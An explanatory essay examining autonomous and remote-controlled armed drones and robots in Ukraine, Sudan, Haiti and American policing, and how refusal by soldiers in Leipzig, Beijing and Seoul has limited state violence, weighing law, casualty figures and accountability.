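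Around 2024, ten drones flew into a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two Russian soldiers in a Ukrainian test, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the area chosen for such an attack.

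Kokhanovskyy makes drones, and a reputation for killing everything in a field may help sell them, so his account needs support from someone who doesn't profit from it. If it is true, people still chose the field and the hour, and the software picked out the men. His boast also suggests that the drones did little to distinguish soldiers from civilians. If they kill everything in the area, they will also kill a farmer who walks into it, and only the people who chose the field could have made sure that it held only soldiers.

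### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Early reports gave two deaths and nine injuries (Outlook India, 2026). Seven weeks later the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators believed no person had been steering the drone.

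The investigators reached their conclusion by elimination. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that none of the six or so in the group was transmitting a radio signal. That rules out ordinary remote control, but is also consistent with an older kind of drone that flies to a set of coordinates. Inside, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars and can analyse pictures on board. A drone might carry one only for navigation, and this one did hold pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with images from its camera.

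The evidence that software selected targets is in the code. The computer was not encrypted, so experts could examine its programs, which they said showed the kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. This is the most important step in the argument, and it depends on Ukrainian officials and specialists, whose country is at war with the drone's owner.

New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed what the computers were. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Russia has not publicly confirmed using drones that select their own targets, but it is quite likely testing them in Zaporizhzhia, where Ukrainian officials say the tests began in May. It is a little less certain that the drone that killed the three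 people was selecting its own target on that flight.

People had still made most of the choices that brought the drone there.

| Choice | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| To attack the city that day | People |
| Which petrol station to fly to | People, before launch |
| Which kinds of object to look for | People, when they trained the software |
| How to stay on course | Software, using terrain pictures that people had loaded |
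| Which object at the station to hit | Software, according to the investigators; most likely a propane tank |
| To kill these three people | Neither; the drone failed to clear a building |

In the last row, the drone was flying to a petrol station when it hit a wall near a student. The software had not mistaken her for a target. If everything had worked, the drone would have blown up propane tanks at the station, and more people might have died.

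People chose the station and left the software to find a propane tank within it, so the drone was not searching the city for victims. The drone probably counts as autonomous under the interpretation given by the chair of the UN expert group, but only for the end of its flight.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, since the operators chose a category of target and not a particular victim. That is hard for a court to answer, but the moral question seems easier, because somebody sent explosives to a place where people buy fuel. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed its test drones at pumps and tanks at petrol stations, as well as at military recruitment centres. Kramer says the reason for this choice is unclear. One possible reason is that propane tanks look much the same everywhere, which makes it easier to train software to find them.

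Ukraine has run its own tests in Crimea with drones that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza found no reports of deaths from them. Experts still disagree about whether autonomous killing has begun. In November 2026 some were warning that it was only months away, according to NPR's Geneva report on WGCU, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*. If the accounts of Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia are right, such killings had already happened at least twice.

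### Sudan

The attacks at Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia together killed at least five people. In Sudan, at least 2,230 civilians died in the war between January and October 2026, and drones of all kinds killed more than 1,630 of them. allAfrica's *2,230 Civilian Deaths in Sudan in 10 Months, Most From Drone Strikes* (2026) reports the Sudan figures from the UN Human Rights Office, which counts only deaths it has verified and believes the real toll is considerably higher.

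The war in Sudan began in April 2023 as a power struggle between the Sudanese Armed Forces and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces. Both sides have hit civilians with drones. The UN counted at least 39 drone strikes on markets in the first half of 2026, along with 16 attacks on healthcare facilities, 17 on fuel depots and tankers, and 20 on civilian vehicles. More than two-thirds of the verified deaths were in Kordofan, in the centre and south of the country, but drones also reached places far behind the front lines.

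The drones' share of the deaths fell from over 80 per cent in the first half of the year to about 62 per cent in the following four months, when they killed roughly 520 of 840 civilians. But allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reports that UN staff documented at least 306 deaths in drone strikes in the first three weeks of October alone. If the two counts cover the same kinds of deaths, more than half of the drone deaths in those four months occurred in those three weeks.

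NDTV's *Over 1,000 Civilians Died In Sudan Drone Strikes* (2026) cites figures from ACLED, an organisation that tracks armed conflicts, showing that drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, including both combatants and civilians. Deaths rose by 600 per cent in a year while drone attacks rose by 81 per cent, so the number of deaths per attack nearly quadrupled. Larger drones, more crowded targets and better reporting could each explain part of that increase.

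None of these figures separates attacks in which a person chose the target from attacks in which software did. Some of the drones came from foreign backers, who could have refused to deliver them. Jenny Chapman, the British minister for Africa, said that both sides were using drones "supplied by their backers".

### Who bears the risk?

For operators, the risk depends mostly on distance. The American crews who flew Predators over Iraq from a base in Nevada could drive home after work. Pilots of short-range drones in Ukraine work within reach of enemy weapons and, as Kramer reports, have become prime targets. Killing a trained crew grounds its drones for a while. A drone that selects its own targets lets the army move crews out of danger, which gives commanders another reason to want autonomy, besides jamming.

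Soldiers at the front are in much more danger. In 2025 the Ukrainian politician Roman Kostenko told the New York Times that drones were causing about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides. That is one side's estimate. Both armies keep their losses secret, so nobody outside them can reliably compare the death rates of drone pilots and infantry. Soldiers attacked by an enemy drone also count as outsiders, because they have no say over it, but they carry weapons and jammers and can shoot at the drone or its crew.

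Civilians have few defences against drones. Short-range drones killed 418 civilians in Ukraine and injured 2,437 in the first half of 2026, up from 218 killed and 1,511 injured in the same months of 2025, according to UN figures reported by The Straits Times. Villages and towns have hung nets over roads, and police in several cities are training specialists to shoot down or divert drones that threaten farmers and repair crews.

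Farmers near Kushuhum, in the Zaporizhzhia region, now harvest three to five hectares a day instead of 30 because they are afraid of drones. Danielle Bell, who heads the UN's monitoring mission in Ukraine, gave the figures in Bluewin's *UN* (2026). The farmers are worse off than the farmer under the patrol route, since some of the drone operators may be looking for people like them.

Civilians in Russia also face a growing risk. According to public sources that Bell cited, Ukrainian attacks killed 250 people and injured nearly 1,600 there in the first half of 2026, more than double the toll of a year earlier. The UN has no access to Russia and cannot check the figures.

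Most of the people drones kill in Ukraine are probably soldiers, so robots have probably not shifted the danger from armies to civilians as a whole. They have let some operators work farther from the danger, while the infantry and the people who live near them are still exposed to it. The operator who chased the cyclist was across a river from her, and she could not make him stop.

### What a casualty count leaves out

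Drones can kill many people without being worse than the weapons they replace. The UN's figures for Ukraine in October 2026 allow a rough comparison. A glide bomb is an ordinary bomb with wings, so an aircraft can release it from a safe distance.

| Weapon | Civilians killed | Civilians injured | Deaths per 100 casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 | 14 |
| Glide bombs | 92 | 331 | 22 |
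| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 | 15 |

A civilian hit by a glide bomb was more likely to die than one hit by a short-range drone. The ranking of weapons by deaths also changes from month to month. UA.News' *Russian shelling claimed the lives of 328 people in September* (2026) reports 87 deaths from short-range drones in September. Deaths from glide bombs doubled between September and October, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026). The table groups long-range drones with missiles, so it can't give a total for drones.

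Judging which weapon is safer for civilians also requires knowing how often each was used and against what. There is one such figure for Kherson, from the province's governor, who said in August 2024 that Russian forces had attacked with drones about 3,300 times in thirty days, killing seven people and injuring 112. That is roughly one death per 470 attacks, a ratio that makes the weapon look mild only if one ignores that residents faced more than a hundred attacks a day.

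Casualty counts can also fall for bad reasons. Drones kill fewer people in a village once they have driven most of its residents out. A farmer who is too afraid of drones to harvest most of his wheat is less likely to be hit, but he loses his living, and the casualty table doesn't include that loss.

In Sudan, the UN counted 3,384 civilian deaths from all causes in the first half of 2025, before drones dominated the war, according to CBS News' *75 killed in Sudan displacement camp by RSF drone strike* (2025). In the first half of 2026 it counted about 1,390, most of them from drones. The drop doesn't prove that drones make war less deadly for civilians, because the earlier months included summary executions and a wave of ethnic violence, and the fighting has since moved. Fewer massacres on the ground would lower the total whatever effect drones had.

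The harm done with drones should be compared with what the same controllers would have done with other weapons. Without drones, the Russian units opposite Kherson could still have shelled the city, and both armies do shell across the river. But a gun crew several kilometres away can't follow one woman on a bicycle or wait for a car door to open. Drones made it possible to hunt individuals, though they may also have replaced some shells that would have killed people at random.

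Kramer reports that some experts argue all weapons should eventually have to carry AI, because a weapon that can examine its target before it strikes is safer than a shell that cannot. This is true for people the controller wants to avoid hitting. An army that wants to spare a school could save many lives with a weapon that recognises schools, but in Kherson, better target recognition would have helped the operators find more cyclists to attack.

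### Robots that keep people alive

Armed forces also use robots to save lives, and the strongest examples involve unarmed ones. Bomb disposal teams have sent robots towards suspicious objects since the 1970s. In Ukraine, small ground vehicles carry ammunition and food along roads where drones would probably kill a driver, and bring back the wounded. In November 2025 a Ukrainian medical battalion said one of its robots had fetched a soldier who had spent 33 days wounded behind Russian positions, after several earlier attempts had failed. If stretcher-bearers had carried him along that route, they and the soldier might well have been killed.

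Robots can also protect civilians who have no part in controlling them, as Ukraine's interceptor drones do in Kyiv by attacking Shaheds. According to Outlook India, Ukraine's defence ministry described a new model in June 2026 for which an operator selects the incoming drone and orders the attack. The interceptor can then carry out the rest of the attack itself. An interceptor that fails could fall on someone, but the drone it targets has nobody on board.

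These robots mostly save people on the controller's own side. Evacuation robots rescue the army's wounded, and interceptors defend its cities. This large benefit is the reason a decent government might buy them, but it does little for villagers on the other side of the front.

A robot's operators can also spare an enemy who surrenders. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered to an unarmed American drone that was spotting targets for a battleship's guns. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier named Ruslan Anitin gestured from his trench to a Ukrainian drone, pleading for his life. The crew spared him and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone. He followed it to the Ukrainian lines while his own side fired at him. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade claimed to have used only ground robots and drones to take a position and capture soldiers.

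Anitin surrendered to the people watching the video, who had to understand his gestures, believe him and change their plan within a few minutes. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told NPR that today's autonomous weapons cannot read such signals the way a person can, and are very likely to misidentify soldiers who are wounded or trying to give up. An army could train software to recognise raised hands, but Anitin also survived because a crew could call off the attack, which is impossible when a drone has no link to its crew.

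## What changes when the police have the robots?

Unlike the drones at Kherson, police robots operate among their own country's public. The people a police robot might harm pay for it through their taxes, and in a democracy they can vote out the officials who write its rules. Although they have no say when an operator decides whether to fire, they may have helped decide whether the police could arm the robot at all.

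The law on killing is also much stricter for police than for soldiers at war. In war, a soldier may generally shoot an enemy soldier on sight, even one who poses no threat at that moment, unless the enemy is surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. A police officer who did the same to a suspected bank robber would be committing a crime in most countries.

### Lethal force as a last resort

Human rights law protects everyone's right to life, including that of violent criminals. The most detailed standards for the police are the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN congress on crime adopted in Havana in 1990. The principles are not a treaty, so nobody can sue a state simply for breaking them, but courts and UN bodies use them to interpret binding treaties.

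Under the principles, officers must try non-violent means first, as far as possible. If they have to use force, they should do as little damage as they can and get medical help quickly for anyone they injure. They may use firearms against people only in these situations:

- to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury
- to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life
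- to arrest a person who presents such a danger and resists, or to stop that person from escaping

Even then, officers may shoot only if milder means are not enough. They must normally identify themselves and give a warning first. Shooting to kill is lawful only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". A government cannot set these rules aside by declaring an emergency.

The principles mention firearms, but it would make little sense if police could avoid them by using bombs instead. An officer who flies an explosive into a person can hardly hope, as an officer with a pistol might, to stop him without killing him. The strictest test should therefore apply to nearly every such attack.

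In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014), the South African lawyer Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, urged the UN Human Rights Council to outline the law on armed drones and to stay involved with autonomous weapons. The Council's involvement mattered for policing because the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) deals with armed conflict and largely leaves policing out. Later that year Heyns told the UN General Assembly that companies were already selling such machines to police and private security firms to control demonstrations, guard buildings and hunt escapees.

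According to the University of Pretoria's *A drone is not a cop*, Heyns objected that even a remote-controlled armed drone "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as using minimum force and helping people in need. He thought autonomous weapons were even worse. His underlying reason, which the legal news service JURIST quotes, was that a state's relationship with people under its protection is very different from its relationship with its enemies in war.

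His objection to autonomous weapons becomes clearer when you try to write the target profile. Software can recognise a tank by its outline, but there is no such outline for an imminent threat to life that nobody can stop by milder means. A man holding a rifle in a shopping centre may be a murderer, a guard, or a customer who has just wrestled the rifle from the murderer. Even if he is the murderer, someone has to judge whether he would put the rifle down if his brother talked to him.

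The best argument for autonomy in policing is speed. A gunman in a school can kill several children while an operator is still finding the right corridor on a screen. That is a good reason to let a machine shut a door or block his path by itself. But a machine that can kill him without an operator also has to identify him correctly, possibly in a corridor full of people running.

### When no officer is in danger

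Police officers often justify a shooting by saying that they feared for their lives. Suppose a driver who has been stopped reaches suddenly into the glove compartment. An officer beside the window may feel unable to wait and see what the driver takes out. If the police have sent a robot to the window instead, its operator can wait, because he is in a van down the street. If the driver takes out a gun and fires, he damages a robot. That is a crime, but police are not allowed to kill someone to protect their equipment.

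The operator can therefore no longer justify shooting as self-defence. He can still shoot to defend someone else, such as a passenger the driver is threatening, a passer-by or another officer within range. If nobody else is nearby, he should have no lawful reason to kill the driver.

The UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials call on governments to give police shields, helmets, bulletproof vests and armoured vehicles so that officers need weapons less. An unarmed robot that carries a camera and a telephone to a barricaded man protects officers in the same way, and police who use it like this should kill fewer people. But if they put a weapon on the same robot, they can also kill him without risking an officer.

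When no officer is at risk, police can still argue that officers would be if they had to go in and make an arrest. Police in Dallas made this argument in 2016.

### Dallas, 2016

On the evening of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old army veteran, opened fire on police officers at the end of a peaceful protest in Dallas against police killings of black men. He killed five officers and wounded nine more. Police cornered him inside a college building, and negotiators talked to him for about two hours. According to the city's police chief, David Brown, Johnson laughed, sang, asked how many officers he had killed, and said he wanted to kill more and had planted bombs.

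Brown asked his tactical team for a plan and approved what they proposed. They fixed about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a remote-controlled bomb disposal robot, drove it up to a wall with Johnson on the other side, and set off the charge, which killed him. This was probably the first time American police had killed someone with a robot.

Brown said the other options would have put officers in grave danger. Johnson was behind a brick corner, and officers would have had to expose themselves to his rifle to shoot him. Critics asked why the police had not kept waiting, or sent the same robot in with tear gas. Johnson was surrounded, had no known hostages, and would have had to sleep eventually.

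The danger gave the officers good reason not to storm the building, but it does not by itself justify the bomb, because they could also have stayed where they were. Under the 1990 principles, the police needed a reason to think that people would die if they waited. They had some reason, since Johnson had just killed five people and claimed to have planted explosives. Police later found no bombs at the scene, but they could not have known that during the night. The killing was defensible on those facts, though it is hard to be confident that it was strictly unavoidable.

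In January 2018 a Dallas County grand jury, a panel of citizens who decide whether to bring criminal charges, declined to indict the officers. Grand juries in Texas meet in secret and do not publish reasons, so the decision gave later police chiefs no rule about when to use a robot to deliver a bomb. American law is looser than the UN principles. Under Supreme Court decisions from the 1980s, courts ask whether a reasonable officer at the scene could have believed that the suspect posed a serious threat, and they do not require the police to have run out of alternatives.

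### San Francisco, 2022

San Francisco debated the use of police robots against people before one had killed anyone there. A 2021 California law requires police forces to get their elected local government's approval for a written policy on military equipment, which includes remote-controlled ground robots and drones. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, added a sentence to the draft policy that forbade the police to use robots as force against any person. The police replaced it with one that allowed robots as "a deadly force option" when the risk of death to the public or officers was "imminent and outweighs any other force option available".

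That wording was muddled, because a risk cannot outweigh an option. On 29 November 2022 the supervisors passed a clearer version by 8 votes to 3. Officers would first have to try other kinds of force or ways of calming the situation, or conclude that these would not work. The words "or conclude" left a large gap, because the police could skip the alternatives if they judged that these would fail. Only the chief or one of two senior deputies could authorise the killing.

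The police said they had no plan to put guns on robots. They owned 17 robots, some out of order. They wanted to be able to attach explosives to them in extreme cases. Supporters pointed to Dallas, and to the gunman who fired on a Las Vegas concert from a hotel window in 2017 and killed dozens of people. They argued that if a robot could end such an attack, it would be wrong to send an officer to die instead.

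Opponents, who included the city's public defender's office, feared that police would kill more readily from a distance and that poor and black residents would suffer most. They also doubted that the police would reserve this option for emergencies. In a shared building, a bomb placed against the wrong wall could also kill neighbours.

On 6 December, after protests at City Hall and a lot of unwelcome attention from abroad, the supervisors reversed themselves in the second vote, which is usually a formality. They voted 8 to 3 to forbid lethal use and sent the question back to a committee. Gordon Mar, who had voted for the policy, said that he had become uncomfortable with the precedent, and that making state violence more remote and less human was not a step forward.

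Both sides argued mostly from one American case. The supporters were right that a complete ban has a drawback, because in a situation like the one in Dallas the police would have to wait or send people in. But waiting is often possible, and a police force that is not allowed to use the bomb has more reason to get good at waiting. Unlike in Dallas, where the chief had to improvise a rule during the night, the residents at risk could at least get the rule changed within a week. The supervisors can change their minds again, since state law makes them review the policy every year.

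### Haiti, 2025 and 2026

Criminal gangs control large parts of Port-au-Prince, the Haitian capital. Since 1 March 2025 a government task force has attacked them with small explosive drones. Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026) explains that the pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone until it explodes. The task force combines Haitian police with nearly 200 foreign contractors from Vectus Global, a company run by Erik Prince, who founded the American security firm Blackwater. Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026) describes the campaign as the only known repeated use of such drones in police operations.

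#### Who gives the orders?

Published accounts differ on who commands the task force. Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé set it up, and JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* cites reports that he controls it. The Latin Times, relying on the Miami Herald, reports that Vectus supervises it. According to an Associated Press story in The Republic, Haiti's National Police does not oversee the task force, even though police units belong to it.

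These accounts may all be true, since Fils-Aimé could have ordered the campaign and left Vectus to run it day to day. But none of them shows who approves a particular strike, or whether the pilot is a Haitian officer or a foreigner. In March 2026 Human Rights Watch called on the government to publish the chain of command. The prime minister, the police and Vectus had not replied to its requests for comment.

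The US government also has leverage over the operation, because the State Department licensed Vectus to export its services to Haiti. If the department withdrew the licence, the company might have to leave. That seems unlikely to happen soon. In July, Morland (2026) reported in *US officials see closer ties with Trump ally Prince’s security firm* that American security officials were planning to work more closely with the company.

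#### How many people have the drones killed?

Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 deaths in 141 drone operations in Haiti between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. At least 60 of the dead were children or adults who reportedly did not belong to criminal groups. For almost the same period, CounterVortex's *New international 'Gang Suppression Force' for Haiti* cites a UN count of 3,497 people killed in all security operations, which suggests drones caused roughly a third of those deaths.

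Each drone in Port-au-Prince probably killed far fewer people than Il Post estimates. Il Post gets about eight deaths per drone, far more than a similar drone usually kills in Ukraine, and the city's crowded streets could explain some of that difference. But Il Post divides the deaths by the number of operations, and one operation may involve many drones. *Inside Erik Prince’s secretive operation taking on Haiti’s gangs* (Paton Walsh and Hu, 2026) reports more than 2,000 strikes by October 2026.

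The UN's office in Haiti, BINUH, separately counts residents with no gang ties whom the drones have hit. The figures below come from its *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026), its report for the previous quarter and its summary for April to June. ABC Color's *ONU* (2025) and Radio Télévision Caraibes' *Plus de 1 100 morts en Haïti en trois mois, selon l'ONU* relay the earliest and latest numbers.

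| Period | Killed | Injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | Not separated | Not separated | 39 |
| October–December 2025, including helicopter fire | 19 | 13 | 32 |
| January–March 2026 | 41 | 28 | 69 |
| April–June 2026 | Not separated | Not separated | 9 |
| July–September 2026 | 4 | 10 | 14 |

Paton Walsh and Hu added up 85 civilian deaths from drones across the UN's reports, but they warn that the record is patchy and some deaths may go unreported. Il Post attributes a recent slowdown in the strikes to the gangs leaving the central neighbourhoods where the task force had attacked most often, so the fall in deaths after March 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that the operators became more careful.

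On BINUH's figures, a smaller share of the people harmed by drones appear to be bystanders than of those harmed by police on the ground. In the first three months of 2026, ground operations killed or injured 930 people, of whom BINUH classed 319, or 34 per cent, as residents unconnected with gangs. Subtracting the ground operations from BINUH's total for all security operations leaves 673 people killed or injured by drones, of whom 69, or about 10 per cent, were such residents. A government that wanted to spare bystanders could fairly cite this as a reason to use drones.

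The comparison depends on whether the dead were correctly identified as gang members, though, and no court tried them first. Many of those counted as gang members may also be children. Paton Walsh and Hu cite an estimate by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, that minors make up 30 to 50 per cent of gang members, and gangs recruit many of them by force.

Belonging to a gang also doesn't make someone a lawful target for police, who may kill him only if he threatens someone else's life and they can't stop him with less force. Human Rights Watch examined seven videos of drones attacking people and vehicles. Some of the people were armed, but none seemed to be doing anything violent or posing an imminent threat. If those videos are typical, many of the other 1,183 deaths were unlawful killings too.

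The worst documented strike on bystanders took place on 20 September 2025 in Simon Pelé, a poor neighbourhood controlled by a gang of the same name. The gang's leader was about to mark his birthday by giving presents to children. A drone exploded near the sports complex where they had gathered, killing nine children aged 3 to 12 and one other person who was not in the gang. Drones of this type send their operators detailed live video, so the operator could probably have seen the crowd. A family in Simon Pelé might go to such an event because nobody else there was giving anything away.

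#### The defence of the drone campaign

The government has mostly defended the campaign by announcing results. In November 2026 Fils-Aimé confirmed that a gang leader, Mathias Saintil, had died during operations that involved explosive drones. "One less gang leader," he wrote, according to Jamaica Observer's *Haitian gang leader killed as security forces intensify operations* (2026). Later that month police claimed that a raid with the task force had killed at least 34 suspected gang members and hurt no civilians. Inquisitr's *Haiti police say Martissant raid killed at least 34 suspected gang members* (2026) notes that nobody had independently confirmed either claim.

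Prince has made the fuller argument, telling Paton Walsh and Hu that gangs used to destroy a police truck every week and slaughter the officers inside, and that air support had ended this. The gangs' record also supports his argument. In July and August 2026 they killed at least 105 residents, including 19 children, in two attacks on Kenscoff, in the hills above the capital. BINUH found that gang violence had fallen sharply in several neighbourhoods after security operations drove gangs out, and that a maternity ward and some street markets had reopened. But police have to stay in an area to keep a gang out after drones have driven it away. By September, gang members were returning to two of the cleared areas, Bel Air and La Saline.

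Prince also said that "wars are won by taking significant numbers of enemy manpower off the battlefield". The legality of the campaign depends heavily on whether this is a war. If the fighting were intense enough, and the gangs organised enough, to count as an armed conflict, the laws of war would let the task force attack gang fighters who were not threatening anyone at that moment. It would still have to consider the risk to civilians, such as the children waiting for presents. Human Rights Watch applies the rules for policing, and Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has called the lethal force against the gangs unnecessary, disproportionate and probably illegal. A government that wants the broader powers allowed in war should at least argue for them openly. Haitian officials have not shown that the strikes responded to a threat to life.

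Residents have little means of making the authorities account for the deaths. By the end of March 2026, BINUH had received no information that the authorities had investigated any of them. Haiti's general election was due in December 2026 and has no new date. People in Simon Pelé are citizens of the state that sends the drones, but they have about as much say over the drones as the farmer has over a foreign army's patrol.

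### Who can stop the police from arming a robot?

In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, promised in an open letter not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans when possible and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws.

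Only the companies can enforce this pledge, by refusing a sale, ending support or suing a customer who breaks a contract that forbids weapons. As with Anthropic's limits on Claude, the maker may not learn of a breach until later. The pledge also would not have stopped the killing in Dallas, because Remotec, the company that made that robot, did not sign it.

American laws on armed robots vary by jurisdiction, and many concern aircraft. Federal law forbids anyone to fly an armed drone without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration. Virginia bars its state and local agencies from deploying armed drones, with a narrow exception for certain rocket and naval sites. North Dakota forbids its police to use drones with lethal weapons, but the ban doesn't cover tear gas or electric shocks. None of these laws covers robots that drive. California's equipment law does, but it requires police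 to get permission and be open about their equipment, and each local government can still allow what San Francisco's supervisors rejected.

| Limit | What it covers | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 UN principles | All police force | Nobody directly; courts can use them to interpret binding law |
| Makers' pledge | General-purpose robots from six companies | Each company, against its own customers |
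| US federal aviation law | Armed drones | The Federal Aviation Administration, with fines |
| Virginia and North Dakota laws | Armed police drones | State courts and officials |
| California equipment law | Police robots and drones, among other equipment | Local elected bodies, each year; residents may be able to sue |
| San Francisco's 2022 ban | Lethal use of the city's police robots | The supervisors and the police department's own leadership |

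Unlike courts, which usually get involved after a killing, an elected body can act before one. But the supervisors depend on the police to tell them what equipment the department owns and how officers have used it. A rule about buying armed robots would not be enough, because the Dallas police had no armed robot until the night they taped explosives to an unarmed one. A ban on lethal use would cover even an improvised weapon, but it would work only if the commander at the scene obeyed it.

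## What is lost when soldiers who could refuse are replaced?

A ban on killing works only if the people at the scene obey it. But disobedience has also saved lives when governments sent forces against crowds and officers refused, stalled or stayed home. Robots that carry out every order would remove that possibility. How much people would lose depends on how often refusal has protected anyone.

### Leipzig, 1989

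On Monday 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in communist East Germany, to demand reform. The authorities had assembled several thousand police, soldiers and factory militiamen. East Germany's leaders had publicly approved of China's killing of protesters that June, and many people in Leipzig expected the same to happen there. Erich Honecker, the country's leader, had told regional party chiefs to prevent further demonstrations, though historians have not found a written order to shoot.

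Some militiamen failed to turn up. Six well-known citizens, among them the conductor Kurt Masur and three local party secretaries, appealed for calm over the city's loudspeakers. Helmut Hackenberg, standing in for the district party chief, phoned Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz, a member of the national leadership, promised to call back. By then the crowd was too large to stop without bloodshed, so Hackenberg and the local police chief told their forces to act only in self-defence. Krenz called back with his approval after most of the marchers had gone by.

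Nobody opened fire. Honecker lost power nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened a month after the march. The men who held back had risked their careers and perhaps prison, but the government that might have punished them soon collapsed. The size of the crowd probably mattered as much as their reluctance. Still, any order to shoot would have had to go through people who plainly didn't want to give it.

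### Beijing, 1989

In Beijing a few months earlier, a much more senior officer had refused an order, but this changed very little. Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, one of China's most prestigious formations, and would not lead it into the capital to enforce martial law. His superiors had given him the order on the afternoon of 18 May 1989, according to the indictment in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order*.

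A six-hour video of General Xu Qinxian's trial appeared online in November 2025. Firstpost's *Trial video of Chinese general who refused to kill youths* reports that Xu attributed his refusal to conscience and professional judgement. He told the court that the students were mixed in with the public, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). An army that can't separate the people it wants to remove from everyone else will hurt both, whatever its commander intends.

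Xu spent five years in prison. The Communist Party expelled him, and he lived in exile from the capital until his death in 2021. The authorities had roughly 300,000 troops to draw on and more than two weeks to replace him, and the 38th went to Beijing under another commander. On the night of 3 June, its soldiers fired on crowds while pushing towards Tiananmen Square. Estimates of the total death toll range from several hundred to a few thousand.

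### Seoul, 2024

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority. The Assembly can demand an end to martial law, so Yoon needed to keep its members from voting. The Constitutional Court found that he had told the special forces commander to "break down the doors, go in and drag out all the people in there" (Korea Herald translation of the verdict, in *SPECIAL NOTE: The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*).

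Several of the officers who obstructed President Yoon's 2024 declaration of martial law in South Korea worked at desks. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how the army's helicopters needed approval from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross the airspace over Seoul. He asked the reason for the flight, got no clear answer, and refused three times, which delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. In another command, the legal director and all six of her colleagues objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers. A legal officer in the Army's 1st Corps advised that its orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops.

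The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, 82 minutes before it voted to end martial law at 01:02, so Kim's delay can't fully explain why the soldiers failed to stop the vote. Lawmakers and citizens had barricaded the entrances, according to the American legal website Just Security. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) describes thousands of people blocking military vehicles and helping lawmakers climb over the walls. Soldiers broke windows to get in, but Won notes that they did not shoot at anyone.

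The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to what it called the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. It still removed Yoon from office, holding that his forces' reluctance didn't make his conduct any less serious.

The South Korean parliament's 2024 vote to end martial law would have achieved nothing if the army had ignored it. ICONnect, a blog on constitutional law, points out that a South Korean president disregarded a similar resolution in 1952. In 2024, President Yoon's cabinet lifted martial law about six hours after he had declared it.

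#### Refusal or slow obedience?

The court's phrase "passive performance" describes something between obeying and refusing. A soldier can ask for the order again, drive slowly, or wait on the wrong side of a bridge. He can later deny that he disobeyed, which makes this safer than saying no but also makes it hard for anyone else to know what he was doing.

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun told his troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge to the island where the Assembly stands, and Won counts him among the night's heroes. One special prosecutor judged that Cho had been passive or had in effect refused, and did not charge him, but a second indicted him in August 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that prosecutors say he told units to bring batons and move towards the Assembly, and didn't promptly withdraw them when his superior ordered him to remove lawmakers. Herald Business'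 *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports evidence that he told units at the bridge to leave their guns in the vehicles. His lawyers say he thought the deployment was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and deliberately kept the troops at the bridge to avoid a confrontation. Both sides could be partly right, since an officer may obey at first and stall later.

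The rewards and punishments have been just as mixed. The defence ministry honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders, Amnesty International reports. In September 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced five commanders who had carried out Yoon's orders to between 9 and 18 years in prison, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). But the following month the same court acquitted eight former officers because prosecutors had not proved that they meant to subvert the constitution, according to The Korea Herald's *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026). Six of the eight had faced charges over sending troops.

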